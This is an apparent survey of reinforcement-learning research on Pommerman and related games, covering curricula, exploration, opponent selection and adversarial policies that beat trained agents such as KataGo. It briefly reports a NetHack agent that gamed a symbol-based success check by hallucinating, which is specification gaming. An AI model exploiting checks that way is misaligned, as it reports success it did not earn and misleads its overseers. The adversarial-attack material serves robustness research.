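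The search with 75 simulations produced faster learning than the one with 150. Kartal and colleagues suggest that the quicker search supplied more moves to copy early in training, when the other workers most needed to learn how to stay safe. But the slower search was hardly a better player. The average rewards that Kartal and colleagues report for search alone work out at these numbers of wins in 200 games:

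| Simulations per move | Wins against the motionless opponent | Wins against the rule-based opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 88 | 77 |
| 150 | 92 | 80 |

Differences of three or four wins could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that weak players are better to copy than strong ones. It does show that doubling the computation for each move isn't worthwhile when skill barely improves.

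The number of search workers mattered less. With 150 simulations per move, three search workers gave slightly better results than one, and six were no better than three. Each extra search worker supplies more moves to copy but leaves one fewer worker to learn from its own play. In another variant, the network chose the moves inside the simulations, which raised average performance but made results vary more between runs.

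Against the motionless opponent, the search with 75 simulations rarely killed itself but tied more than half its games. It probably couldn't look far enough ahead to find any benefit in crossing the board. Its random simulations also had two flaws that favoured keeping away from the opponent. The simulated searcher often died after laying a bomb because it fled at random, and the simulated opponent often blew itself up, which the real one never did.

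The trained networks did better than the search against this opponent because they also learned from results. Learning from results has a drawback when the opponent makes mistakes, because imitating the planner doesn't change the reward, and the network still receives +1 when the rule-based player kills itself.

### Blocking fatal moves

An agent doesn't need a full search to avoid its own bombs. Gao and colleagues wrote a filter that checks each of the six actions before the network chooses one. For the square where the agent would end up, the filter compares two numbers:

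- the fewest steps from there to a square that no bomb can reach
- the number of steps before the first bomb covering that square explodes

The filter blocks any action that wouldn't leave the agent time to escape. In the long corridor with only one safe sequence of moves, it would leave only the correct move at each step.

If the whole board is visible and no bomb or opponent moves, the filter never blocks the best action. In a real game, a move that the filter allows may still be fatal, because an opponent can step into the only exit. In the team game, the filter treats squares that the agent can't see as walls.

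With this filter, PPO learned to beat the motionless opponents, which it had never done without the filter. Gao and colleagues then tested the network, with no further training, against SimpleAgent in three trials of 100 games for each version of Pommerman. In the free-for-all, it won 40 to 43 games per trial against three SimpleAgents, where an equally strong player would win about 25. In the team version, two copies of the network won 65 to 76 games per trial.

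Skynet used a simpler filter, which treated moving bombs as if they were still. It also prevented an agent from laying a bomb when its teammate was close, or when the agent was in the range of another bomb. The second rule prevents some accidents but also rules out deliberate chain explosions. The filter and network together took about 3 of the 100 milliseconds that the competition allowed per move. Skynet came second among the learning agents in a competition with 25 entrants.

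Gao and colleagues suggest removing the filter once the agent has basic skills, so that its rules no longer restrict the agent's strategy. The network may then make fatal moves, because it was never penalised for them during training.

The filter prevents most false negative losses, which also makes attacking more attractive relative to waiting, but it doesn't prevent false positive wins. Skynet won about 70% of its games against SimpleAgent, but only about 10% against a modified SimpleAgent that lays a bomb only when it is certain to kill. The modified player has far fewer chances to blow itself up, so many of Skynet's wins against the original may have come from that player's mistakes. But the modified player may also be harder to kill for other reasons, and Gao and colleagues didn't tally how the games were won. In training, they avoided the problem by using opponents that never laid bombs.

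### Starting near the end of a game

A novice agent that must survive eight bombs to clear a path has a 1.7% chance of surviving them all, but a 60% chance if the game starts after the seventh. *Backplay* (Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a training schedule. The agent first started at a random point within 32 steps of the end of a recorded game. The starting point then moved back to between 24 and 64 steps from the end, then to between 56 and 128, and so on until the agent played whole games.

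The method uses the recorded positions but not the recorded moves, so the agent can find a better way to win than the recorded player did. An agent that only copies moves can't be expected to do better than the player it copies.

They also estimated the saving for an agent walking to a goal $M$ steps away. Suppose each step takes it closer with a small probability α, and training moves the start back $m$ steps at a time. The amount of experience it needs grows as

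$$\frac{M^2}{m}\,\alpha^{-m} \quad\text{instead of at least}\quad M\,\alpha^{-M/2}$$

For a goal 20 steps away, with α = 1/4 and $m$ = 2, this gives 3,200 instead of about 21 million, ignoring constant factors. The number is smaller because several short sequences replace one very unlikely sequence. The estimate assumes that a position's value depends only on its distance from the goal, which isn't true in Pommerman.

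In the Pommerman test, the recorded player and all three opponents were copies of a tree-search program. The program won 22 of its 35 matches in a small competition in June 2018, according to Resnick and colleagues' paper introducing the game. The learning agent used PPO and the simulator's own scoring. After training on 100 boards, the Backplay agent clearly beat its opponents. PPO learned almost nothing when it always started from the beginning, or when it started from random points throughout the recorded games.

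The agent won 416 of 1,000 games on ten new boards, with win rates ranging from 18% to 85% across the boards. The ten rates average 53%, so the agent must have played more games on some boards than on others. Its overall win rate of 41.6% is well above the 25% expected for each of four equal players.

The gradual schedule mattered less in an easier task. When Resnick and colleagues trained agents to cross 100 mazes, starting from random points on a recorded route worked almost as well as gradually moving the start back along it. Neither method worked on new mazes. A recording of a poor route can also slow learning, because the agent spends its early training far from any better route.

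Backplay doesn't prevent false positive wins, and a badly chosen recording could make them more common. If a recorded game ended because the last rival blew itself up, the agent's first training games start just before that mistake. The rival may already be trapped beside its own bomb, so the agent only has to stay alive to win. A researcher could avoid this by choosing recordings in which the recorded player makes the final kill.

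### Returning to promising positions

Without a recording, the agent must find its own way to a win. One approach is to reward exploration with a bonus. Random network distillation (RND), for example, trains one network to predict the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. The trained network predicts poorly on screens it has rarely seen, and the agent receives the prediction error as its bonus.

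*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes two reasons why such agents fail. They can lose track of promising areas they have found. They can also fail to get back to a distant area because they keep making random exploratory moves on the way.

Their method, Go-Explore, saves positions and returns to them:

1. It picks a saved position, favouring promising ones.
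2. It restores that position in the simulator.
3. It explores from there with random moves.
4. It saves any new kind of position it reaches, or a better route to one it already knows.

To keep the archive manageable, Go-Explore shrinks each screen to a coarse image and treats positions with the same image as one.

In Pommerman, returning to saved positions could greatly reduce how much an agent has to play. An agent with a 60% chance of surviving each bomb it lays needs about 60 games, on average, to survive eight in one game if it restarts after every death. If it can save its position after each escape and return there when it dies, it needs to lay only about 13 bombs in total.

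A saved route is just a list of moves that worked once, so Go-Explore trains a network to play reliably. Training starts near the end of the best routes and moves the starting point back towards the beginning, much like Backplay. The game randomly repeats some of the agent's actions during training, so the network can't rely on memorising a route.

This worked in games where bonuses and ordinary tree search had failed. *Go-Explore* (2019), an earlier paper on the method, notes that standard Monte Carlo tree search scores 0 on both Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. Go-Explore's trained networks beat the average human score on both games.

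Ecoffet and colleagues also compared Go-Explore with a novelty bonus on a simulated robot arm, which earned a reward only for putting an object on the right shelf. Both methods used the same description of the arm's positions. The agent with the bonus never found a reward, even with 50 times as many frames as Go-Explore needed for exploration. It received bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably.

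### Hard-exploration games in 2025 and 2026

Methods that can restore saved positions now score far above human level on the classic hard Atari games. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) run many copies of a game in parallel, with mostly random moves. When a copy loses a life, it restarts from the surviving copy with the highest score or, if several are tied, from the one in the least familiar position. Like Go-Explore, the method then trains a network on the best routes.

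| | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 | 1,187 |
| RND | 8,152 | -3 | 1,859 |
| MEME, a later bonus method | 9,429 | 7,821 | 2,583 |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 | 6,954 | 2,281 |
| Mhammedi and Cohan | 196,312 | 101,972 | 6,436 |

The Pitfall score is close to the maximum of 112,000. Go-Explore came equally close in 2020, but only when its designers gave it the player's room and position. The new method's exploration failed on Montezuma's Revenge without the measure of novelty. Training the final networks took far more frames than finding the routes. The researchers also helped the method during exploration, for instance by turning off the timer in Pitfall and treating any loss of points as a death.

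Agents that can't restore earlier positions are much further behind. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) tested an agent called Wayfarer that plays one copy of a game from start to finish. It learns multi-step skills, called options, from how positions connect, without using the score. In the detective game Private Eye, reaching a gun one move at a time takes about 600 correct decisions. Within the first 6% of training, Wayfarer had learned a single option that reaches it.

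On ten of the hardest Atari games, Wayfarer's median score was 0.69, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1. In Pitfall, Wayfarer learned to jump over holes and climb ladders, but neither it nor any agent it was compared with finished with a positive score.

Other recent results differ on how much a bonus helps:

- *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) rewards an agent for learning progress, so that unpredictable noise doesn't keep attracting it. The agent made progress in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND.
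- *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) reports that an agent without any bonus was competitive with agents that had one in Craftax, a long survival game.
- *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) found that curiosity uncovered useful game mechanics in Game Boy games but wasn't enough to finish them.

Language models can explore in another way, by forming theories about a game's rules and testing them as they play. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games with no stated rules or goal and no intermediate rewards. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as a person playing for the first time. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July.

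Scores then rose quickly. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with a special test setup, according to Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

The software around the model greatly affects its score. Zeng and colleagues raised scores on the public games to about 99% by having models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what happened and use it to plan. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), much of the gain came from letting the model keep its earlier reasoning as it played. These results show that a model can find an unstated goal with little trial and error, but not whether it can tell an earned win from a lucky one.

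### When exploration finds an unearned win

Better exploration can make unearned wins easier to find. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent that had to reach a character called the Oracle in the dungeon game NetHack. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained it in 2024 with added rewards based on a language model's judgement of progress. The agent learned to take a drug that made it hallucinate, which made another creature look like the Oracle. The success check used only the displayed symbol, so the agent received the reward. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored more deeply.

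Mhammedi and Cohan had a similar problem in Montezuma's Revenge. Their method discovered a new bug in the game, so they had to add a rule that treated exploiting it as a death.

In Pommerman, restoring saved positions would make lucky wins especially easy to collect. If an opponent left alone destroys itself half the time, a program that saves a safe position and repeatedly waits from there needs only two attempts on average to record a win. To earn a win, the agent must still clear a path with about 13 bombs and then attack successfully. The first win in the archive would therefore probably be lucky, and a network trained from the end of that game would practise waiting.

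The program could instead save only wins by the agent's own bombs, but this would ignore skilful traps, just as rewarding only those wins would.

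## Does it matter which opponents the agent trains against?

An opponent without bombs can't lose on its own, so the agent or its partner earns every win, and a researcher doesn't have to separate lucky wins from skilful ones. The choice of opponent matters more generally because a win shows only that the agent's policy beats that opponent.

*Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared two agents with the same configuration. One trained only against a fixed baseline player, and the other also used self-play. The agent without self-play beat the baseline by an average score of 14.5 to 0.1 over 20 matches, but lost to the self-play agent 14.3 to 0.7.

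An opponent's mistakes can also make an agent more cautious. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained drones to race each other, with higher rewards for passing gates and finishing laps ahead of the rival. Their agent averaged 5.9 metres per second while its rival was still flying and 5.3 after the rival had crashed. Slowing down is sensible because an agent with no rival left only needs to finish safely. But if rivals crashed early in most training races, the agent would get little practice at racing against an opponent.

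### Opponents without bombs

Gao and colleagues trained Skynet against opponents that either stood still or moved at random without laying bombs, because they wanted the network to learn "true 'killing' skills" and not to rely on an opponent's flaws. The drawback is that Skynet never faced an enemy bomb in training before it entered the competition. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also took away a Pommerman opponent's bombs so that the opponent couldn't eliminate itself by accident.

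Meisheri and colleagues introduced opponents' bombs gradually. Their agent played 10,000 games against a motionless team, then 20,000 against SimpleAgent without bombs, and finally 60,000 against the ordinary SimpleAgent. They then mapped where the trained agent went in 50 games against each type of opponent. It explored most widely, and laid bombs farthest from its own corner, against the two opponents without bombs. Those opponents can't break the wood around them, so the agent has to go to them. Against the ordinary SimpleAgent, it could stay closer to its corner and wait for the enemy to arrive.

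This agent also had a modified reward. To separate the two effects, Meisheri and colleagues trained one agent with the easier opponents and the game's own reward, and another with the modified reward but no easier opponents. Both agents that started with easier opponents learned faster than the one that didn't, which supports the researchers' view that the opponents mattered.

The gain in skill was still small. The table shows the share of 1,000 team games that the agent won before and after this training, with no filter on its moves.

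| Opponent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Motionless team | 11.1% | 17.9% |
| Ordinary SimpleAgent | 33.1% | 34.7% |

The improvement against the motionless team is too large to be due to chance, and the agent earned all of those wins. The difference against SimpleAgent could easily be due to chance.

The order in which an agent learns its skills may matter too. Peng and colleagues found that an agent that hadn't learned to lay bombs next to wood early in training could still learn advanced skills later, such as kicking bombs or luring an opponent into its own blast. But it never learned to bomb the wood, even when they restored the original discount factor. An agent has less need to clear a path if it can win by luring opponents into their own bombs.

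### Rewards that fade out

Opponents without bombs make wins cleaner but no more frequent. To help agents reach their first wins, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, used an exploration reward that fades out. They trained simulated four-legged "ants" and humanoids in contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty shoot-outs, where a body that moves at random almost never wins. The reward at step $t$ was

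$$r_t = \alpha_t\,s_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\,R$$

$s_t$ is the exploration reward for basic skills such as standing and walking. $R$ is the reward for the result of the contest, typically +1,000 for a win and -1,000 for a loss, and the agent receives it only at the last step, $T$. The weight $\alpha_t$ fell steadily to 0, usually within the first 10 to 15% of training, after which the agent was rewarded only for the result.

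Bansal and colleagues compared these agents with others that kept the exploration reward throughout training. The agents whose exploration reward had faded out won clearly more often in both sumo and the shoot-out. With a permanent exploration reward, sumo wrestlers learned only to stand and move towards the centre of the ring. Goalkeepers learned to stay upright but not to defend, and kickers carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it.

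Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Collective Intelligence from Massive-Agent Cooperation and Competition*, changed the reward in three phases. In their game, Lux, two teams gather fuel and build cities, and the team with more city tiles after 360 turns wins. The first phase rewarded basic steps such as building tiles and collecting fuel. The second paid only at the end, according to the square root of the difference in city tiles. The third paid +1 for a win and -1 for a loss. The researchers tested each combination against the program that had won a public Lux competition:

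| Rewards used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Win or loss only | about 0% |
| Basic steps only | about 50% |
| Basic steps, then win or loss | about 70% |
| Basic steps, then margin of victory | 85% |
| All three in order | above 90% |

The middle phase was useful even though its reward, the margin of victory, came just as late as the win or loss. An agent that loses every game still gets a higher reward for a narrow defeat than for a heavy one.

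In Lux, an agent can also win without earning it, because an opponent's city disappears if it runs out of fuel at night. Early in training, teams often built more than they could fuel. Chen and colleagues didn't report how many wins came from an opponent's collapse.

Agents can sometimes learn without a fading reward. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) rewarded only wins and losses in a strategy game where each player tries to capture the other's base. An untrained network almost never reached the enemy base at the normal distance, so they started the bases 2 to 6 squares apart and widened the gap in stages, up to 17 to 28 squares. Each stage ended when the network won at least 60% of 512 games against a random player. The final agent beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Starting close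 together would help less in Pommerman, because an untrained agent's own bombs are just as dangerous to it at any distance from the enemy.

### Playing against copies

In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the agent, so it improves as the agent does. When the agent learns to avoid risks, its copy also stops destroying itself, so the agent wins less often by waiting.

The earlier example of the clumsy attacker shows how this works. Each player either waits or makes one attack, which kills the attacker with probability 0.4 and the other player with probability 0.1. Nobody destroys itself in any other way, and the two attacks are independent. With ties scored as -1, the agent's expected returns are:

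| | The copy waits | The copy attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent waits | -1.0 | -0.20 |
| The agent attacks | -0.8 | -0.42 |

When an agent plays a copy of itself, it does better to wait if the copy attacks and to attack if the copy waits. Training therefore pushes both players towards a mixture in which each attacks in about 48% of games. If ties score 0, waiting is better whatever the copy does, and both players end up hiding. Self-play can limit passive play, but only if the scoring makes a tie worse than a risky attack.

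### Choosing among earlier versions

An agent that trains only against copies of its latest policy faces a single style of play, so it can learn to beat that style and forget how to beat others. Bansal and colleagues instead drew opponents at random from earlier versions of the policy. They tested four rules for how far back to go, then had the sumo wrestlers trained under each rule compete against each other. The table shows their average win rates.

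| Opponents used in training | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Most recent 20% of training | 40% | 36% |
| Most recent half | 63% | 36% |
| All of training | 35% | 50% |

Training against only the latest version was worst for both bodies. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the best range differed because an untrained ant is still a fair opponent in a small ring, while an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps. An agent can beat that humanoid just by staying on its feet, so the win is a false positive. Leaving out the oldest versions removes many of these wins.

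Bansal and colleagues also found that agents trained against one opponent for a very long time did badly against opponents from other training runs. Training three policies together, with each facing the others and their earlier versions, produced clearly better humanoid wrestlers but made little difference for ants. Even so, other researchers later found ways to make some of Bansal and colleagues' agents fail.

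More recent studies have produced conflicting results on whether agents benefit from training against earlier versions of themselves. *ShuttleArena* (2026) found that simulated badminton players kept improving for longer when they trained against a wider range of opponents. But Straka and colleagues reached superhuman play using only the current policy as the opponent. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) also found that the current policy was the best training opponent in a four-player card game. Agents trained this way won 43.5% of games against a fixed rule-based player, compared with 40.6% for agents trained against earlier versions. Agents trained only against the rule-based player did worst, at 37.8%, even though they were tested against the same player. Patwa trained each agent only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

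Another approach is to choose opponents according to how often the agent beats them. In prioritised fictitious self-play, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes, the probability of choosing opponent $B$ from a pool is

$$P(B) = \frac{f(p_B)}{\sum_C f(p_C)}$$

Here $p_B$ is the agent's win rate against $B$, and the sum covers every opponent in the pool. With $f(p) = p(1-p)$, the agent mostly plays opponents it beats about half the time, while with $f(p) = 1-p$ it mostly plays those it loses to.

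Favouring equal opponents can backfire in Pommerman, because win rates include lucky wins. Consider an agent that always hides safely, and a pool of three opponents that differ only in how often they destroy themselves:

| Opponent destroys itself | Hiding agent's win rate | Share of games with $p(1-p)$ | Share of games with $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| In half of games | 50% | 74% | 31% |
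| In 90% of games | 90% | 26% | 6% |

The rule that favours evenly matched opponents would never choose the careful player, the only opponent that hiding can't beat. Under this rule, the best match would be a player that blows itself up half the time. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) uses this rule but chooses 10% of opponents uniformly at random, which would give the agent some games against the careful player.

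An agent that always trains against strong opponents can lose every game, and then it learns little about which moves were better. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) had a language model improve its game-playing policies using feedback from matches. In all three games tested, the policies were weakest when they always faced the top four opponents. Gradually harder opponents worked best in two of the games, and letting the model choose its opponents worked best in the third.

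*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes a simulated fighter pilot that trained first against easy scripted opponents, then against harder ones once it was winning more than half its fights. Later it met challenging opponents more often, but each opponent's share of the fights stayed between 0.2% and 11.7%.

### A full training programme for Pommerman

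Huynh and colleagues trained an agent using easier opponents, a fading exploration reward and self-play. The agent first faced a motionless team, then players that moved at random and dodged explosions but had no bombs, and finally players that moved and laid bombs at random. It moved on from each team after reaching a 55% win rate against that team.

The exploration reward was 0.1 for each power-up and 0.005 for each bomb laid. The game reward was +1 for each dead enemy, -1 for the agent's own death and -1 for a tie. As in Bansal and colleagues' method, a weight α shifted the total from exploration to the game. But instead of following a fixed schedule, α depended on the average number of enemy deaths per game, $x$:

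$$\alpha = 1 - \tanh(1.2x)$$

| Average enemy deaths ($x$) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on exploration (α) | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The paper's description of the experiment gives α as 0 at the start of training, but its formula gives 1. Only 1 fits the researchers' explanation that a beginner receives the full exploration reward and no penalty for killing itself. With α at 1, a beginner has a small incentive to lay bombs, and if it dies, it loses only the exploration rewards it could still have collected.

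The formula also lets the exploration reward rise again. When the agent first met the moving players, it killed fewer of them, so α rose and the agent went back to collecting power-ups and laying bombs. It eventually passed this phase. An agent whose exploration reward faded on a fixed schedule also beat the motionless team after about 5 million steps, but never got past the moving players. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that a different schedule might have worked better.

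After these phases, five copies of the agent trained in a population with the three rule-based players, which remained so that the learners would not forget earlier skills. If a learner's win rate fell below 45%, another learner could replace it. The learners now received only the game reward.

The matchmaking favoured stronger opponents only slightly. It used Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, to estimate each candidate's probability of beating the learner, then weighted the candidate by $e$ raised to the power of that probability. A candidate certain to win was only 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one certain to lose. Even if the rule-based players had no chance of winning and the learners were all equal, rule-based players would make up about 31% of a learner's opponents.

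### Does the programme prevent lucky wins?

The programme prevents lucky wins at the start, because a team can't reach 55% by hiding from opponents that have no bombs. By the time the agent meets opponents with bombs, it has practised killing opponents and escaping its own blasts, so it has less to gain from hiding.

The protection weakens once the opponents have bombs, because an enemy's self-destruction then raises both the agent's reward and $x$. If a team hides safely while each of its two enemies independently destroys itself in half of all games, an average of one enemy dies per game. α therefore falls to 0.17, just as it would for a team that killed one enemy per game, and the hiding team earns an average game reward of +0.25 without killing anyone.

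This team would win only 25% of its games, too few to advance. It would be stuck, with most of its encouragement to explore already gone. If each enemy destroyed itself in 75% of games, the team would win 56% and advance to self-play without having fought.

How often this happens depends on how well the random bombers avoid their own bombs, which Huynh and colleagues don't report. They describe trained agents that trap enemies and kick bombs at them, so the agents clearly learned to fight. But they didn't count how many enemies died from their own bombs. If α depended only on deaths from the agent's bombs, hiding wouldn't reduce the exploration reward, although the count would miss skilful traps.

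### How strong was the agent?

During self-play, the learners' Elo ratings rose from 1,040 to 1,160 over 200 million steps. A rating measures strength only relative to the other players in the population. Each match transfers points from the loser to the winner, so the rise in all five learners' ratings may mostly reflect more wins against the three rule-based players.

Tests against opponents not used in training give better evidence. In *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026) trained agents for the card game Gin Rummy that beat random players in over 99% of games. Their best agent won only about 34% of games against a rule-based expert that no agent had trained against. Tougher training opponents were one of five changes that together raised this figure from about 30%.

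Huynh and colleagues tested their final agent against Pommerman's SimpleAgent and nine competition entries:

| Opponent | Type | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleAgent | Rule-based | 98.85% |
| Skynet | Learning | 96.23% |
| Navocado | Learning | 88.33% |
| Neoteric | Rule-based | 87.69% |
| dypm | Tree search | 30.00% |
| Five others | Tree search or communication between partners | 1.75% to 8.89% |

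These percentages may leave out ties. The researchers describe 100 round-robin matches, but 96.23% can't come from exactly 100 games, though it fits 51 wins in 53. Leaving out ties would also explain why the agent's Elo rating almost equals dypm's despite its win rate of only 30% against dypm. If each pair played 100 games, the agent may have beaten Skynet in only about half of them and tied most of the rest.

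The agent never trained against a tree-search player or a team that communicated. Its heavy losses to those opponents could therefore come from unfamiliarity, or from its own inability to look ahead or coordinate with its partner.

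## Can an agent learn to win by making its opponent fail?

Huynh and colleagues' agent lost heavily to types of opponent it had never met in training. Other researchers deliberately search for such weaknesses by training one agent, the adversary, against a fixed opponent, the victim, until the adversary finds behaviour that makes the victim fail.

A Pommerman agent that hides can win because its opponent fails by itself, whereas an adversary causes the failure of a victim that would have played well against someone else. Researchers can distinguish these cases by measuring how often the opponent fails against a player that does nothing. If a Pommerman opponent blows itself up in 50% of games against a motionless player and in 80% against the trained agent, the agent caused roughly the extra 30 percentage points. The comparison is imperfect because the opponent may kill the motionless player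 before it would have blown itself up.

### Winning without standing up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries to beat the simulated fighters that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play. The victims' policies stayed fixed, and each adversary learned with PPO from a single reward at the end of the game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or tie. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as its victim.

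In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of games. The adversary won 86%, although it never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

The runner lost less than 1% of games against a blocker that was lifeless or moved at random, so it wasn't falling by itself. This also suggests that an unfamiliar opponent isn't enough to make it fall. In the penalty shoot-out, however, lifeless and random goalkeepers won as many as 30% to 50% of games, so some of an adversary's wins may come from kickers that would have missed anyway.

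Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker from the runner by fixing the runner's information about the blocker's body at a typical starting position. The table shows how often each blocker won.

| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner doesn't see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The runner won 99% of games when it couldn't see the adversary, even though the adversary still lay on the same track and followed the same policy. The adversary must therefore have been winning through what the runner saw, not by getting in the way. The result also shows that the runner was able to stay on its feet and finish. But hiding the opponent is a poor defence in general, since the normal blocker won far more often against a runner that couldn't see it.

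In sumo wrestling, an adversary loses if it lies down, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88% of games, one victim fell over while trying to tackle it. Kneeling won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, fewer than ordinary opponents won.

### Who gets the points when a wrestler falls?

The two groups scored a sumo match differently when a wrestler fell before its opponent had touched it. Bansal and colleagues called the match a tie, which gave both wrestlers -1000. Gleave and colleagues counted it as a win for the wrestler still standing.

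| How the match ends | Standing wrestler, original rule | Standing wrestler, later rule |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent falls after contact | Win (+1000) | Win |
| The opponent falls without contact | Tie (-1000) | Win |

Under the original rule, a wrestler whose opponent collapses untouched scores no better than if it had fallen itself, so it has no incentive to learn a pose that topples opponents from a distance. The later rule gives the full reward for that pose. Neither rule depends on why the opponent fell, so the original one withholds the reward whether an untouched opponent lost its balance unaided or reacted badly to what it saw. The original rule also limits easy wins against untrained humanoids, because the wrestler has to touch them before they fall over.

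In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) counted wins and ties separately. Their own adversary also receives predictions of the victim's next move from a network that imitates the victim.

| Opponent of the victim | Humanoid wins | Humanoid ties | Ant wins | Ant ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary opponent | 7% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Gleave and colleagues' method | 22% | 39% | 10% | 31% |
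| Bui and colleagues' basic method | 73% | 15% | 2% | 79% |

If all the humanoid ties in the second row were falls without contact, the later rule would raise that adversary's win rate from 22% to 61% with no change in its behaviour.

Bui and colleagues attribute the many ties between ants to the victim's ability to tie just by dropping to the ground untouched. Their reward probably contributed too, because they trained the adversary on its own reward minus the victim's. With the original scores, that difference is 2000 for a win, -2000 for a loss and 0 for a tie, so a tie becomes worth pursuing even though the game scores it as badly as a loss.

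In You Shall Not Pass, Bansal and colleagues used a similar rule, giving a successful blocker +1000 if it was standing at the end and 0 otherwise. Under that rule, the adversary that won 86% of games lying down would average -140, because it would earn nothing for its wins and lose 1000 points in each of the other 14% of games. A normal blocker that won 47% of games and always finished standing would average -60, a better score despite winning fewer games.

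### The Go program that passed too early

Bansal and colleagues' fighters were well below human ability, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with more skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, Wu's Go program. Their adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network in its tree search to predict KataGo's replies.

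An untrained adversary would lose every game to full-strength KataGo, so it first trained against an early version and moved to stronger ones as its win rate rose. It could also learn from lost games, because it made the same extra predictions about the board as KataGo.

The first adversary won by making KataGo pass. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row, and under the rules in these games an area counts for a player only if it contains no enemy stones. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board. KataGo passed while those stones were still there, and the adversary passed too, so the game ended with KataGo getting no points for its large area.

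Wang and colleagues examined 250 games in which KataGo played without search, at about the level of a top-100 European player. It passed and lost in 247 and won the other three. After its last move, it always rated its chance of winning above 99.5%. On average, it expected to win by about 135 points when it was one move away from losing by about 86.

KataGo had trained under the rules by which it lost, and its settings specified them. The researchers had also switched off its features for following human customs. These facts count against calling the loss a technicality, even though human players would have agreed to remove the stray stones.

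To test whether passing caused KataGo's losses, the researchers added a hard-coded rule that stopped it from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,600 games. Like hiding the blocker, this control removed one suspected cause and left the rest of the game unchanged.

Tests with simpler opponents show how much the adversary contributed to KataGo's losses. An earlier KataGo network, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that placed stones at random, so it was failing with almost no help from its opponent. With the passing rule, it no longer lost to that opponent. The later network was harder to beat. The best simple strategy, playing random moves near the edge of the board, won 45% of the games in which KataGo played first, while the trained adversary won over 99%.

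When the researchers repeated the attack on the repaired program, they found a second weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. The adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. It still won 36 of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

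### Defences and new attacks

The obvious defence is to train the victim against the adversary. When Gleave and colleagues did this with the runner in You Shall Not Pass, the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But a new adversary did at least as well as the first by tripping the runner. A runner trained only against the adversary also got worse against normal blockers. Training against both kinds of opponent mostly prevented this, although the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

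In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with rings as starting points for a small share of its training games. The original adversary almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested a later version of this defence and two others. In the first, KataGo practised on hand-made positions. In the second, a victim and an adversary trained in turn for nine rounds. For the third, the researchers built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, in case KataGo's type caused the weakness.

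| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Positions the victim searched per move |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions (May 2024 version) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

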